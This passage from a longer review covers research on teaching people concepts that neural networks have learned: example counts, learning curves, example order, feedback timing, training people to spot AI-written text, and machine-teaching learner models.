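The retina study also doesn't prove that people learned the network's own concept. The checks on new photographs showed that the five features differ between men and women, but not that the network relies on them. Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up scoring about as well as the network, which they consider consistent with people having learned everything the researchers extracted from it. But people and the network could reach the same score by different methods. Better evidence would be that people and the network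 do worse on the same pairs, as novices and professionals did with the chicks.

### When knowing the feature is not enough

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments with coloured figures had a very different outcome. Each figure consisted of 30 to 55 small patches in clearly distinct colours, arranged in five horizontal or vertical bars, which the researchers call segments. The number, size and colour of the patches varied between figures. There were five categories to choose from, so chance accuracy was 20%.

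In the first experiments, two features predicted the category. One was the figure's overall shape, or how its segments fitted together. The other was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. The researchers then tested people on figures with scrambled segments, which had no recognisable shape but still contained the second feature. People scored between 20% and 24%, except when the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, which showed that those who scored in this range had learned only the shape.

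The researchers then made shape less reliable by scrambling a fifth of the training figures as well. People could identify those figures only by the second feature, but they kept relying on shape, and their scores on the second feature stayed between 18% and 24%. Nobody switched features during training. Learners may see little reason to look for a better rule when the one they have works four times out of five.

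When the second feature was the colour of the whole figure, 12 of 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape was less reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone used both features, although an ideal learner would have.

So far, this could all be a failure to find the second feature while an easier one was available. The next experiment therefore scrambled every figure, leaving only one useful feature. Four new groups of ten people each trained on a different one, and the researchers then tested them on new figures:

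| Feature that predicted the category | Score |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Location and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The neural network learned all four. People learned the colour of the whole figure quickly and were right 94% of the time after 100 training trials. They had ignored patch size completely while shape was available, but learned it at least partly once shape was gone. They also had 500 training trials instead of 300, but the most likely explanation is that shape had kept them from finding patch size.

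Removing shape did not help with segment colour or patch location, and neither did the later attempt with a hint, longer viewing and higher pay. For the hint, Malhotra and colleagues told three new groups of ten which kind of feature to look for and showed them two examples with it highlighted. Training lasted 300 trials according to the paper's results section, but 500 according to its methods section. The patch-size group beat chance again, but did not do clearly better than the group given no hint.

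### Is memory the obstacle?

Malhotra and colleagues think these features demand too much of the learner. Someone who knows that the colour of one segment matters still has to discover which colour goes with which category. One way is to memorise all five colours in a figure, compare them with earlier figures from the same category, and discard any colour that does not come up again. The researchers suggest that this strains or exceeds people's visual memory.

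The order of the scores fits this idea. A figure has one overall colour and one average patch size, but five segment colours and dozens of patches. However, limited attention would produce much the same order, and so would visual crowding, in which neighbouring objects make each other harder to recognise. The researchers mention both as limits that affect people but not networks.

A rough calculation shows that people had plenty of information. After one figure from a category, there are five candidate colours, four of them irrelevant. Each irrelevant colour has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in the next figure from that category, so on average one is left after two figures and almost none after four. Someone with a notepad could therefore work out all five categories from about 20 figures, and the volunteers saw hundreds. If a notepad helped volunteers learn the categories, memory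 would be the obvious explanation for their failure; otherwise, they would probably be having trouble reading the colours off the figure.

The hint these volunteers received was also much weaker than the lessons on chicks and retinas, which gave learners a complete rule, either that a round bead means male or that a darker ring around the optic disc does. Malhotra and colleagues told people that the colour of a segment mattered, but not which colour meant which category, so the volunteers still had to work out the most laborious part themselves. We therefore can't conclude that segment colour is harder to use than the darkness of a ring.

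A better experiment would give different groups increasing amounts of help and look for the step at which scores jump:

| Help for the learner | What a jump at this step suggests |
|---|---|
| The kind of feature that matters | They had not found the feature |
| The complete rule | They had not worked out which value goes with which category |
| The rule on a card that stays in view | They had forgotten the rule |
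| The card, with the feature highlighted in every picture | They could not pick it out from its surroundings |

The studies of chicks and retinas went straight from no help to the complete rule, so without help their learners may have been missing the feature, the mapping to categories, or both. Malhotra and colleagues helped people only with the feature. If people were also told the complete rule for segment colour, they would have to remember only five pairs of colours and categories, and most would probably manage. The location of a patch might still be difficult, since it is harder to describe and to pick out among dozens of others.

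How a teacher explains the rule could also matter. In *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, learners watched a narrated video that first showed each required feature on its own, then showed varied examples and items outside the category. Two highlighted examples, as in the experiment with coloured figures, give a learner much less information.

Groups of ten are also too small to rule out that some people can learn these features. If one person in ten had the ability, about 35% of random groups of ten would include nobody who had it. Malhotra and colleagues' other experiments reduce this worry but don't remove it. In one, people saw each figure for only a tenth of a second but had 450 training trials, and again nobody in the segment-colour or patch-location groups learned the task. But such a brief view makes it even harder to take in five colours, so this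 failure is less informative than one with longer viewing would be.

Nobody in these experiments practised for more than 500 trials, whereas the people who learned to identify faces under visual noise in Gold, Bennett and Sekuler's study did thousands. Memory load could plausibly explain the failures with segment colour and patch location, and why a hint did not help. But this remains a guess until someone tests it by giving volunteers the complete rule on a card and several days of practice.

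## Too few examples, bad order and missing feedback

The volunteers who never learned to sort figures by the colour of one segment had up to 500 training trials, which is plenty for some concepts but far too few for others. Learning also depends on the order of the examples and the feedback after each answer. A teacher can change any of these without changing the concept, so we can conclude little about the concept from a failed lesson until someone has tried such changes.

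### How many examples are enough

Suppose a model calls a scan suspicious whenever its brightness is above some cut-off, and a learner has to work out the cut-off from labelled scans picked at random. If none of these examples falls among the 10% of all scans that lie just above the cut-off, the learner can't tell whether the cut-off is at the bottom or the top of that range, and may misjudge a tenth of all new scans. A random scan misses the range with probability 0.9, so n random scans all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ. That probability is still 35% after 10 examples and drops below 5% only after 29. If the range holds 1% of scans instead, getting below 5% takes 299 examples.

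A teacher who knows the cut-off can teach it with two scans, one just below it and one just above. This works only if the learner already knows the concept is a cut-off on brightness, and teachers often misjudge what learners assume.

Random examples are also a poor way to teach rare cases. If a type makes up 1% of the population, a random set of 100 examples has a 37% chance of not including it. Chick sexers, who learn from whatever birds they are given, have this problem.

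These figures apply to an ideal learner who remembers every example and draws every valid conclusion. Real people forget, so they usually need more examples. When people fail, researchers can give the same teaching set to a simple learning program. If the program can't learn the concept either, the set is probably too small. This check is imperfect because people can also use their knowledge of the world, but it is much fairer than comparing them with the original model. In the retina study, for example, the network had learned from thousands of photographs, while the people practised on only 50 pairs.

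### Learning curves

Nobody can calculate how many examples a real person needs, so researchers have to measure it. They test learners at intervals and plot their scores against the amount of practice.

If the learning curve is still rising when the lesson ends, the experiment stopped too early to show what people can learn. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it may mean that learners have learned all they can from this kind of lesson, or that they haven't found the right idea yet. Biederman made no progress on the pictures of chicks until an expert showed him where to look.

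A small experiment can miss sudden learning of this kind. Suppose a learner who hasn't found the rule has a 5% chance of finding it in each block of 100 trials. If ten people train for five blocks each, there is an 8% chance that none of them will find it (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08) and the researchers will see ten flat learning curves. Yet by the same arithmetic, 92% of people would find the rule within 50 blocks.

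Averages hide sudden learning even when it does happen. Imagine that every learner scores 50% until they discover the rule and 95% from then on, and that a tenth of the remaining learners discover it in each block. After k blocks, the group's average is

95 − 45 × 0.9ᵏ

This gives 68% after five blocks and 79% after ten. The smooth curve makes it look as if everyone is gradually getting better, though nobody has ever had a true accuracy of 68%. A researcher who read it that way might give everyone more practice, even though the people still at 50% needed a hint.

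Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, found that group curves rose gradually in several standard experiments on animals, including pigeons, rabbits and rats, even though most individual animals improved abruptly. People learning a visual category may behave differently, especially if the category has no simple rule to discover, so researchers have to look at each person's answers.

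One way to do that is to line up the individual learning curves at the point where each person seems to have learned the concept, then average them. But this can create a jump where none exists. For example, if the chosen point is the start of each person's first run of ten correct answers, scores will jump there even for people who improve slowly, because the next ten answers are correct by definition. Researchers should run simulated gradual learners through the same procedure and check that the real jump is bigger.

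It is also tempting to extend a curve and read off where it will end. Suppose a group scores 50% before training, 60% after one block and 66% after two. Two common types of curve pass exactly through these points, where t is the number of blocks:

| Curve | After 3 blocks | After 10 blocks | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 + 25 × (1 − 0.6ᵗ) | 69.6% | 74.8% | 75% |
| 50 + 40 × t / (t + 3) | 70.0% | 80.8% | 90% |

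After the third block, the two predictions differ by less than half a point, too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. So data from early training can fit a curve that levels off at 75% about as well as one that levels off at 90%. Neither formula accounts for people getting tired or suddenly noticing something. Researchers can therefore only safely find out what happens after ten blocks by running all ten.

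### The order of the examples

Someone teaching two kinds of moth can show all the examples of one kind and then all of the other, or mix them. Grouping the examples by kind makes it easier to notice what moths of the same kind have in common. Mixing them puts different kinds next to each other, which makes it easier to notice how the kinds differ.

Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity Matters*, combined 238 comparisons from 59 studies. On average, mixing examples from different categories was better than presenting them in blocks, one category at a time, by 0.42 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings, where the task is typically to recognise an artist's style, and 0.34 for mathematical problems. For lists of words, blocks were better by 0.39. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled each other and when the members of each category varied a lot.

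Many machine concepts have categories that look almost the same, while the examples within each category vary a great deal, as with male and female retinas. If a lesson on such a concept showed the categories in blocks and failed, researchers should try mixing them before concluding much about the learners. However, we can't predict from an average over many materials how much mixing would help with a particular new one.

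*Learning Painting Styles* (Kang and Pashler, 2012) supports the idea that mixing helps because it lets people contrast the categories. Mixing also spreads the examples of each category over time, and people generally remember things better when they meet them at intervals, so spacing could explain the benefit instead. The study tested this by spacing out one artist's paintings without showing other artists' work in between, and the extra time alone did not help.

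Another choice is whether to start with easy examples. Gradually fading the exaggeration helped Talbot and colleagues' learners with moths, but *When Does Fading Enhance Perceptual Category Learning?* (Pashler and Mozer, 2013) shows that this doesn't always work. Starting with easy examples raised scores during training but not on the final test when the items varied only in length or duration. It raised final scores considerably when the length of a line predicted the category and other, irrelevant features also varied. In a similar experiment with colour saturation, the benefit declined once people stopped getting feedback.

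This suggests that easy examples mainly help people find the relevant feature, and do little for people who already know what it is. It also shows that scores during training can mislead, because without the final test an experimenter would have thought that starting with easy cases worked every time.

Some concepts also have parts that a teacher can introduce one by one. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight using a balance that compared only two at a time. Merge sort does this efficiently by repeatedly merging short sorted rows into longer ones. Some people learned to merge two sorted rows before they learned to sort, while others started with sorting. Those who learned merging first understood more, and some of them rediscovered the strategy of dividing the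 problem into smaller ones. When learners also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned, they adapted their strategies and performed better.

Ai and colleagues explain the effect of order with a result from learning theory, which gives a number of examples, m, that is enough for a learner who picks any rule that fits all of them:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers possible, ε is the error rate we accept, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. For an error rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, a learner choosing among a million rules needs about 170 examples, and one choosing among a thousand needs about 100. Someone who can already merge can treat merging as a single step when they learn to sort. The sorting method then has a much shorter description, and the learner has fewer alternatives of that length to rule out.

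People don't go through a list of a million rules, so the formula can explain why order should matter but can't predict by how much. A fair comparison of lesson orders also has to test both groups after they have finished both lessons, because people who learn to sort in the second lesson have had more practice with the materials.

### Feedback and its timing

Learners who never find out whether their answers were right have little chance of correcting a wrong idea. How soon they need that feedback may depend on the kind of category.

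Psychologists often study this with pictures of stripes that vary in width and tilt. In a *rule-based* category, learners can put the distinction into words, such as "wide stripes are A". In an *information-integration* category, they have to combine several dimensions before deciding. An item might belong to A if

width + tilt > c

when both are measured on suitable scales. This is easy to write down, but people have no natural way to add a width to an angle, and usually can't describe what they are doing even when they have learned to do it.

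Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning*, gave people feedback either immediately or after a delay of up to ten seconds. The delay did not affect how well people learned the rule-based category. On the information-integration category, people with delayed feedback scored lower, and more of them resorted to simple rules that could only partly succeed.

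The researchers explain this by proposing that people have two learning systems. One tests rules the learner consciously holds in mind, so it still works when feedback is delayed. The other gradually links pictures to responses, and works only if feedback arrives while the trace of the picture and the response is fresh.

Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) cast doubt on this in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*. They reproduced the result when a pattern resembling the test pictures filled the screen during the delay. The difference between the two kinds of category disappeared when the pattern was fixed and less similar to the pictures. It also shrank when people were told the correct category instead of only that they were wrong. The similar pattern may have interfered with people's memory of the picture, an explanation that doesn't require a second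 learning system.

The same dispute has continued with longer delays. In *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning* (2014), Smith, Boomer and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of each short block of trials, and found that people could still learn a rule but not an information-integration category. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky replied in *Deferred Feedback Does Not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems* (2019) that the rule in the earlier study needed only one dimension. They found that deferring feedback also harmed the learning of a rule that combined two.

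Whichever theory is right, late feedback can make a learnable category look unlearnable when people have to combine several features. Neural networks often use many weak features together, so their concepts may be affected. An experimenter can avoid the problem by naming the correct category right after each answer, while the picture is still on the screen. If people still fail, late feedback isn't the cause.

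### Teaching people to recognise AI-written text

Researchers have tried many ways of teaching people to distinguish texts written by a person from texts written by a language model. Software can often make this distinction. *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic detectors on 500 texts, half of them by humans, and the two together reached 88% accuracy. The texts therefore contained useful evidence, whether or not readers could notice it.

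Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tried very short lessons. They asked crowd workers to judge stories, local news and recipes, written either by people or by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The 390 workers in the first group had no training. Another 1,170 got one of three lessons, and everyone then judged five texts:

| Lesson | Stories | News | Recipes | Overall |
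|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Advice on what to look for | 50% | 56% | 50% | 52% |
| Three texts, with answers and explanations | 57% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Three pairs of texts, with answers and explanations | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the three single texts produced a statistically clear improvement overall, and the improvement was not clear for any one kind of text. The pairs did no better, although seeing human and machine writing side by side ought to have helped people notice the contrast. But with 1,950 judgements per group, a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

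The lesson with single texts did change what people paid attention to. In samples of their comments, the share about form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%, and the share about content doubled to 50%. Clark and colleagues consider content more useful to look at, because GPT-3 already wrote fluently. But three examples can't show a learner much. If a telltale mistake occurs in one text in ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three random texts contains it.

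Five answers per person are also too few to draw a learning curve. The experiment supports a claim about very brief lessons, but later writers have generalized it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious readers on Amazon, cites the experiment for the general statement that training does not close the gap, though the same passage adds that people who use language models every day can be very accurate.

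Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Real or Fake Text?*, gave 241 university students far more practice by turning the task into a game. Each round began with a human-written sentence, and further sentences appeared one at a time. Most passages switched at some point to machine-written text, usually from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Players had to stop at the first machine-written sentence, and then saw whether a human or a machine had written each one. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

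One class got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit. Its scores did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The other class got a detailed guide to the mistakes language models make, and credit that depended on points. Its scores rose with practice (the correlation was 0.42). Both classes saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was not enough to improve the first class's scores.

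We can't tell what made the difference. The second class had the guide and a reason to try hard, and its members played an average of 148 rounds each, compared with 46. If its weaker players stopped earlier, the average score in late rounds would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

Lack of effort was clearly a problem. In some rounds the passage switched to an unrelated news article. Dugan and colleagues had expected this switch to be trivial to spot, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. Some players had also noticed that they could earn points without reading by always picking the last sentence, and the researchers had to remove long runs of identical guesses. When people do this badly on a task they can easily do, their low scores on the real task are poor evidence of what they can learn.

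*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on feedback because its participants were randomly assigned to groups. The 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and had to say which was which. Half learned the answer after every pair, while the others got no feedback until the end. Over 17 scored pairs, the feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. Only the feedback group improved as it went along.

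Since 65.1% is an average over the whole session, people were probably doing better by the end. They would have finished near 75% if they started at the other group's level and improved steadily, but closer to 65% if they improved quickly and then levelled off. A final round without feedback would show how much they had retained, and another a week later would show whether they could still do it.

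Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Participants started with wrong ideas about machine writing, such as that it would be stiff. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. They seem to have been applying a wrong rule, and reading more texts without seeing the answers would probably not have fixed that.

### Practice without much progress

Kalashnikova and colleagues also tested 214 people on their 500 texts, which covered ten genres. People were right about 59% of the time, and about 37 judgements per person remained after quality checks. They report a learning effect of 0.1–0.2% and call it practically negligible. That is right if the figure covers the whole session, but if it is the gain per text, it would add up to roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

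Tiredness can also hide learning. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news written by language models, people's accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements but fell after about 30, as they got tired and increasingly called everything fake. A straight line fitted through a rise and a fall comes out nearly flat, so someone who looked only at the overall trend could wrongly conclude that nobody had learned anything.

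Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see learning where there may be none. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), a companion study to *Can Humans Tell?* on the same website, had people rate how human or machine-like each text seemed. The average rating drifted in one direction early in the session and then settled, which the paper takes as a sign that people were getting better at detection. But the average could also drift because people became more suspicious of every text, which would not change d′, their ability to tell human and machine texts apart. The ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly, so a change in suspicion is at least as plausible.

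Teachers of English gained a little more from minimal training in *ArguGPT* (2023), where they correctly identified the source of student-style essays 61.6% of the time before it and 67.7% after. A program trained on the same collection of essays reached 99%, so the teachers still had much to learn.

### People who had already learned

Some people are extremely good at recognizing machine-written text without having had lessons in it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first gave 60 magazine and newspaper-style articles to five people. Four, who rarely used language models or never used them for writing, were close to chance. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience similar to the fifth person's, and all four did well.

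The five experienced readers caught 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers had a d′ of about 0.1. The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on one of the study's 300 articles.

The readers got no feedback during the experiment, but they had probably had a lot of it before. Someone who asks a language model for a draft knows that the model wrote it, so every session at work provides labelled examples. People who choose such work may also read more attentively to begin with. Still, the researchers picked the four new readers for their experience before seeing their scores, so it is unlikely that the first reader was just a lucky find.

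Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, got a similar result from 19 people who worked or studied in language technology. They judged texts in their native languages, mostly in pairs, and averaged 87.6% accuracy. Scores were near 100% on several sets of texts but only about 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues also report that seeing a few labelled examples first made people more accurate, but their evidence is weak because the people who saw examples mostly judged different texts from those who didn't. On one set of Chinese questions and answers, which allows a closer comparison, people scored 99.6% without examples and 100% with them, so there was almost no room to improve.

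Differences in training may not explain why brief training failed in these studies, longer training helped a bit and readers with years of experience succeeded, because the texts changed too. Clark and colleagues' untrained workers identified 58% of texts correctly when the machine was GPT-2, and 50% when it was GPT-3. Their version of GPT-3 continued text, and they had given it three human-written samples to imitate. GPT-4o is a chatbot, and experienced readers recognise its writing by features such as words it uses often and vaguely optimistic endings. The articles they judged could also be much longer than the passages in the earlier study, which were little over 100 words. The success of some readers with GPT-4o's articles therefore doesn't show that anyone could have learned to recognise GPT-3's stories.

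The form of the question also affects accuracy. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions, the 59% on single texts in Kalashnikova and colleagues' study corresponds to about 63% on pairs. That is close to the 65% that Czech readers reached with feedback, though the languages, genres and models also differed.

A learner may also master one model's habits without learning to recognise machine writing in general. In Fischler's press release *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Liam Dugan warns that language models' mistakes keep changing and that people will have to keep training. One of Russell and colleagues' experienced readers, for example, caught between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when the texts came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers had o1-pro write in a way meant to seem more human, the same reader caught none. The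 other four readers still caught at least 87% of these articles.

To measure the effect of teaching, researchers would have to keep the texts the same and change only the lesson. They could randomly assign people to 3, 30 or 300 examples, with or without immediate feedback, and test everyone on new texts from the same model and from a different one. If scores rose with practice on the first model but stayed at chance on the second, people would have learned to recognise one model's style. Teaching them to recognise machine writing in general would then require examples from several models.

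## Teaching designed for the wrong learner

A lesson can fail because the teacher has misjudged how the learner thinks, even if it has enough examples, a sensible order and prompt feedback. This risk is greatest in *machine teaching*, where an algorithm is given a concept and picks the examples to teach it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where a program has to work out the concept from examples it is given.

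The program needs a *learner model* to compare possible teaching sets. This model consists of assumptions about what the learner believes at the start and how examples change those beliefs. The program then searches for the examples that would bring such a learner closest to the target. If real people differ from the model, examples that are ideal for the modeled learner may be useless to them.

### Two examples or three

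Suppose the concept is "above 60", and the items are the whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the teacher shows that 60 does not belong and 61 does, a learner who expects a cut-off can work out the answer for every other number, so two examples are enough. The *teaching dimension* of a concept is the smallest number of examples that singles it out from all the others the learner considers possible. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) also gives a teaching dimension of two for a cut-off on the numbers 1 to 10.

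The teaching dimension depends on the learner as well as the concept. Someone who also considers bands, such as 61 to 80, cannot tell from these examples whether 95 belongs. They need a third example, showing that 100 belongs, because any band that contains 61 and 100 also contains everything in between. Someone who thinks the concept could be any collection of numbers needs to see all 101 labels.

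A learner's *prior* is how likely they think each possible concept is before they see any examples. If a learner thinks all bands are equally likely, 80 bands are still possible after they see 59 and 61, and only 12 of those contain 95. The learner therefore gives 95 a 15% chance of belonging and will probably say no. If they always choose the likelier answer, they will get the numbers up to 80 right and nearly all the higher ones wrong. They will score about 75% on a test with equally many items on each side of 60.

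The cause is clear from this person's mistakes, which are all at the top of the scale, far from the difficult cases near the cut-off. A single example at 100 would fix the problem. A researcher might instead conclude that the person had half learned the concept and needed more practice near the cut-off, but more examples there would not help.

### Why did the teacher show me that?

People also draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with a pair of equations:

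P_teacher(e|c) ∝ P_student(c|e)^α

P_student(c|e) ∝ P_teacher(e|c) P(c)

Here e is an example, c is a concept, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In the teacher's equation, a teacher is more likely to show an example if it would make the student more confident of the right concept. The number α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is near 0 the choice is almost random, and when it is high the teacher nearly always picks the best example. In the student's equation, a student finds a concept more probable if a teacher of that concept would have been likely to choose this example, and if the concept was plausible to begin with, as measured by the student's prior, P(c).

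Each equation uses the other's result, and many pairs of strategies satisfy both. Shafto and colleagues therefore start with a teacher who picks at random from the examples that fit the concept, then apply the two equations in turn.

For example, suppose a student thinks the concept is equally likely to be "above 60" or "61 to 80", and the teacher shows one number that belongs, 70. A teacher picking members at random would show 70 one time in 20 if the concept were "61 to 80" and one time in 40 if it were "above 60", so the student should give "61 to 80" a probability of 2/3. If the student believes that the teacher is trying to help, with α = 1, that probability rises to 4/5, because someone teaching "above 60" would have been more likely to show a number above 80, which would have ruled out "61 to 80".

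A student can learn from what a teacher leaves out, but this misleads the student if the teacher isn't choosing examples the way the student assumes. A program that considers only cut-offs doesn't need to show a number near 100, but a trusting student may infer from the omission that such numbers don't belong to the concept.

How well people learn from examples depends partly on how they believe the examples were chosen. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes an experiment by Shafto and colleagues in which people had to work out the boundary of a hidden rectangle from labelled points. People did better with points that a helpful person had chosen, typically near the corners, but the benefit shrank when the experimenters told learners that the same points were random. Researchers who test an example-picking algorithm should therefore tell participants how it picks examples,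 or at least tell every group the same thing.

### Networks with private codes

Having many solutions becomes a practical problem when the teacher and student are both neural networks. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch studied such pairs in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017). The teacher receives a concept and outputs examples, from which the student guesses the concept.

Engineers usually train the teacher and student networks jointly, adjusting both to reduce the student's errors. This procedure doesn't require the examples to illustrate the concept. The teacher could present a picture of a giraffe for "dog" and a hippo for "Siamese cat", and a student trained to match would still answer perfectly. The examples would be a private code, and a person who saw the giraffe could not infer "dog". Theorists call such arrangements "coding tricks" and have proposed rules to exclude them. One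 rule requires that the student still learn the concept when someone adds more correct examples to the teacher's.

Milli and colleagues' remedy was to train the networks one after the other:

1. Train the student on random examples of each concept.
2. Stop changing the student, and train the teacher to pick examples for it.

In step 1, the student learns how examples ordinarily relate to concepts, for instance that the points it sees lie inside the rectangle it has to guess. In step 2, the teacher has to rely on that relationship, because the student will no longer adapt to an arbitrary code.

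The resulting examples looked sensible. For rectangles, the teacher gave points close to opposite corners. For concepts defined by properties such as colour and shape, a good pair of examples shares only the required properties. To teach "red", for instance, the teacher picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. It chose such pairs 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for a jointly trained teacher. To teach a broad category such as "ape", it always picked two animals whose closest shared category was the target, which the jointly trained teacher did at most 20% of the time.

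### Would the examples work on people?

Milli and colleagues then tried the examples on people. In one experiment, each concept was a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two values, or peaks, such as 4 and 16. Sixty online workers saw two example lines for each of ten concepts. Half of the workers got the teacher network's examples and half got random ones. For each concept, they rated five test lines from 1 to 5 on how likely each was to belong. Their ratings for a concept counted as correct only if they rated the two lines at the peaks above 3 and the other three at 3 or below.

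People who saw the chosen examples got 18% of the concepts right, and people who saw random ones got 8%. Someone who picked ratings at random would get about 3.5%. The best participant scored 70% with chosen examples and 20% with random ones.

The chosen examples helped, but most people still failed. Milli and colleagues suggest that many expected the concept to have a single peak. If the examples had lengths of 4 and 16, these people would have thought a line of length 12 was a good member of the category, but it was not a member. Nobody had told the participants that every concept had two peaks, which the network had learned in training.

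The explanation that people expected one peak is plausible but probably incomplete. The peaks could be at 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20, and in four of the ten concepts they were neighbours, with no test line between them. Someone who expected one broad peak could have got all four of those right and scored 40%. The strict scoring must also have lowered the scores, because one bad rating out of five made the whole answer wrong. If the ratings were independent, getting 18% and 8% of concepts right would correspond to getting about 71% and 60% of single ratings right. Milli and colleagues could have tested the one-peak explanation by checking whether people did much worse when the peaks were far apart, as it implies.

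In the other experiment, 80 workers learned ten concepts defined by one or two properties. After two examples, they sorted four new images, two of which fit the concept, so chance was 50%. The group shown chosen examples scored 76%, and the group shown random examples scored 71%. People tended to give colour too much weight, which would have misled them whenever shape, size or border mattered instead.

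People learned less in these experiments than the student network did, and Milli and colleagues think the difference in priors is one reason. A student network's high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the same examples will teach people. The experiments don't show how well people would learn from a private code, because no participant received examples from the jointly trained teacher.

### Different ideas of similarity

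Learner models also assume which items people find similar. To see how much these assumptions matter, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had a program teach 480 people to label the items in a grid. Depending on the condition, the grid held either 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by their features, or 36 blank cells, where only position mattered. The program revealed the label of the most central item in each category, and people labelled the rest. The program assumed that people would give each item the label of the nearest revealed example.

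The researchers shuffled the program's copy of the grid to varying degrees. An example in the middle of a category on the program's grid could then be on the person's grid at the edge of that category or next to a different category. People generally scored higher when the two grids were more alike.

Sucholutsky and colleagues estimate that a teacher that labels everything correctly but has a poorly matched grid (an alignment score of 0.3) does about as well as one that gets 40% of labels wrong but has a well-matched grid (0.8). This comparison is indirect, because no participant had a teacher that made mistakes. The researchers simulated the mistakes afterwards by changing the answer key.

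A better-matched grid did not reliably help when each category filled a column. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people had a strong prior against columns, and several participants labelled the grid in other tile-like patterns. A lesson could therefore fail even if the program represented the items correctly, because people expected a different kind of category.

The Chinese characters in Mac Aodha and colleagues' study may be a case of mismatched similarity in material other than artificial laboratory grids. Learners scored 46% when the algorithm picked the images using a neural network's measure of similarity, but 59% with random images. Both groups saw heat maps, so the algorithm's selection seems to have made the lesson worse. The fourth image it chose was a difficult example of the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. Everyone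 in that group saw the same 20 images in the same order, so one poor choice could lower the whole group's score, whereas each learner in the other group got a different random set.

### When the learner lacks a feature

A learner may be unaware of a feature that the teacher relies on. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses this problem for programs that learn by imitation. Its example has five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points. An expert heads for the right-hand end and then moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell. As far as it can tell, the expert is just avoiding the middle, so moving between the two worst cells would be an equally good imitation.

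An expert can sometimes teach better by performing below its best. Here, it would do better to move between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner might still mistakenly use the cell to the left, but it would lose much less by doing so.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the *teaching risk*, which is 0 if the learner can see everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can see nothing that does. In the five-cell example it is 1, because the only cell the learner can recognise is worth nothing. A learner that matches the expert perfectly on the features it can perceive may still have a lower true score, by up to the teaching risk times the distance between the two behaviours, measured on all the features. The remedy is to teach the learner the missing feature, because further demonstrations cannot remove this uncertainty.

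The learners here were programs, but a chess player studying AlphaZero's moves could have a similar problem. The player can see which move AlphaZero chose, but perhaps not the feature of the position that makes the move good. If so, an easier position where that feature is obvious might teach the player more than AlphaZero's most brilliant move.

### How wrong can the teacher be?

No learner model is exactly right, so it is useful to know which mistakes in the model do serious harm. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) prove several results on this question in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*. Their learner starts with a prior score Q₀(h) for each possible rule h. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate and is at most 1. If η is 1, a single contradiction eliminates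 the rule. To answer a question, the learner picks a rule with probability proportional to its score.

The teacher looks for the smallest teaching set that should bring the learner's expected error down to ε. Suppose it knows everything except the prior, for which it has an estimate Q̃₀ that satisfies

(1 − δ₁) Q₀(h) ≤ Q̃₀(h) ≤ (1 + δ₂) Q₀(h)

for every rule h, with δ₁ below 1. Then the learner's expected error after the lesson is at most

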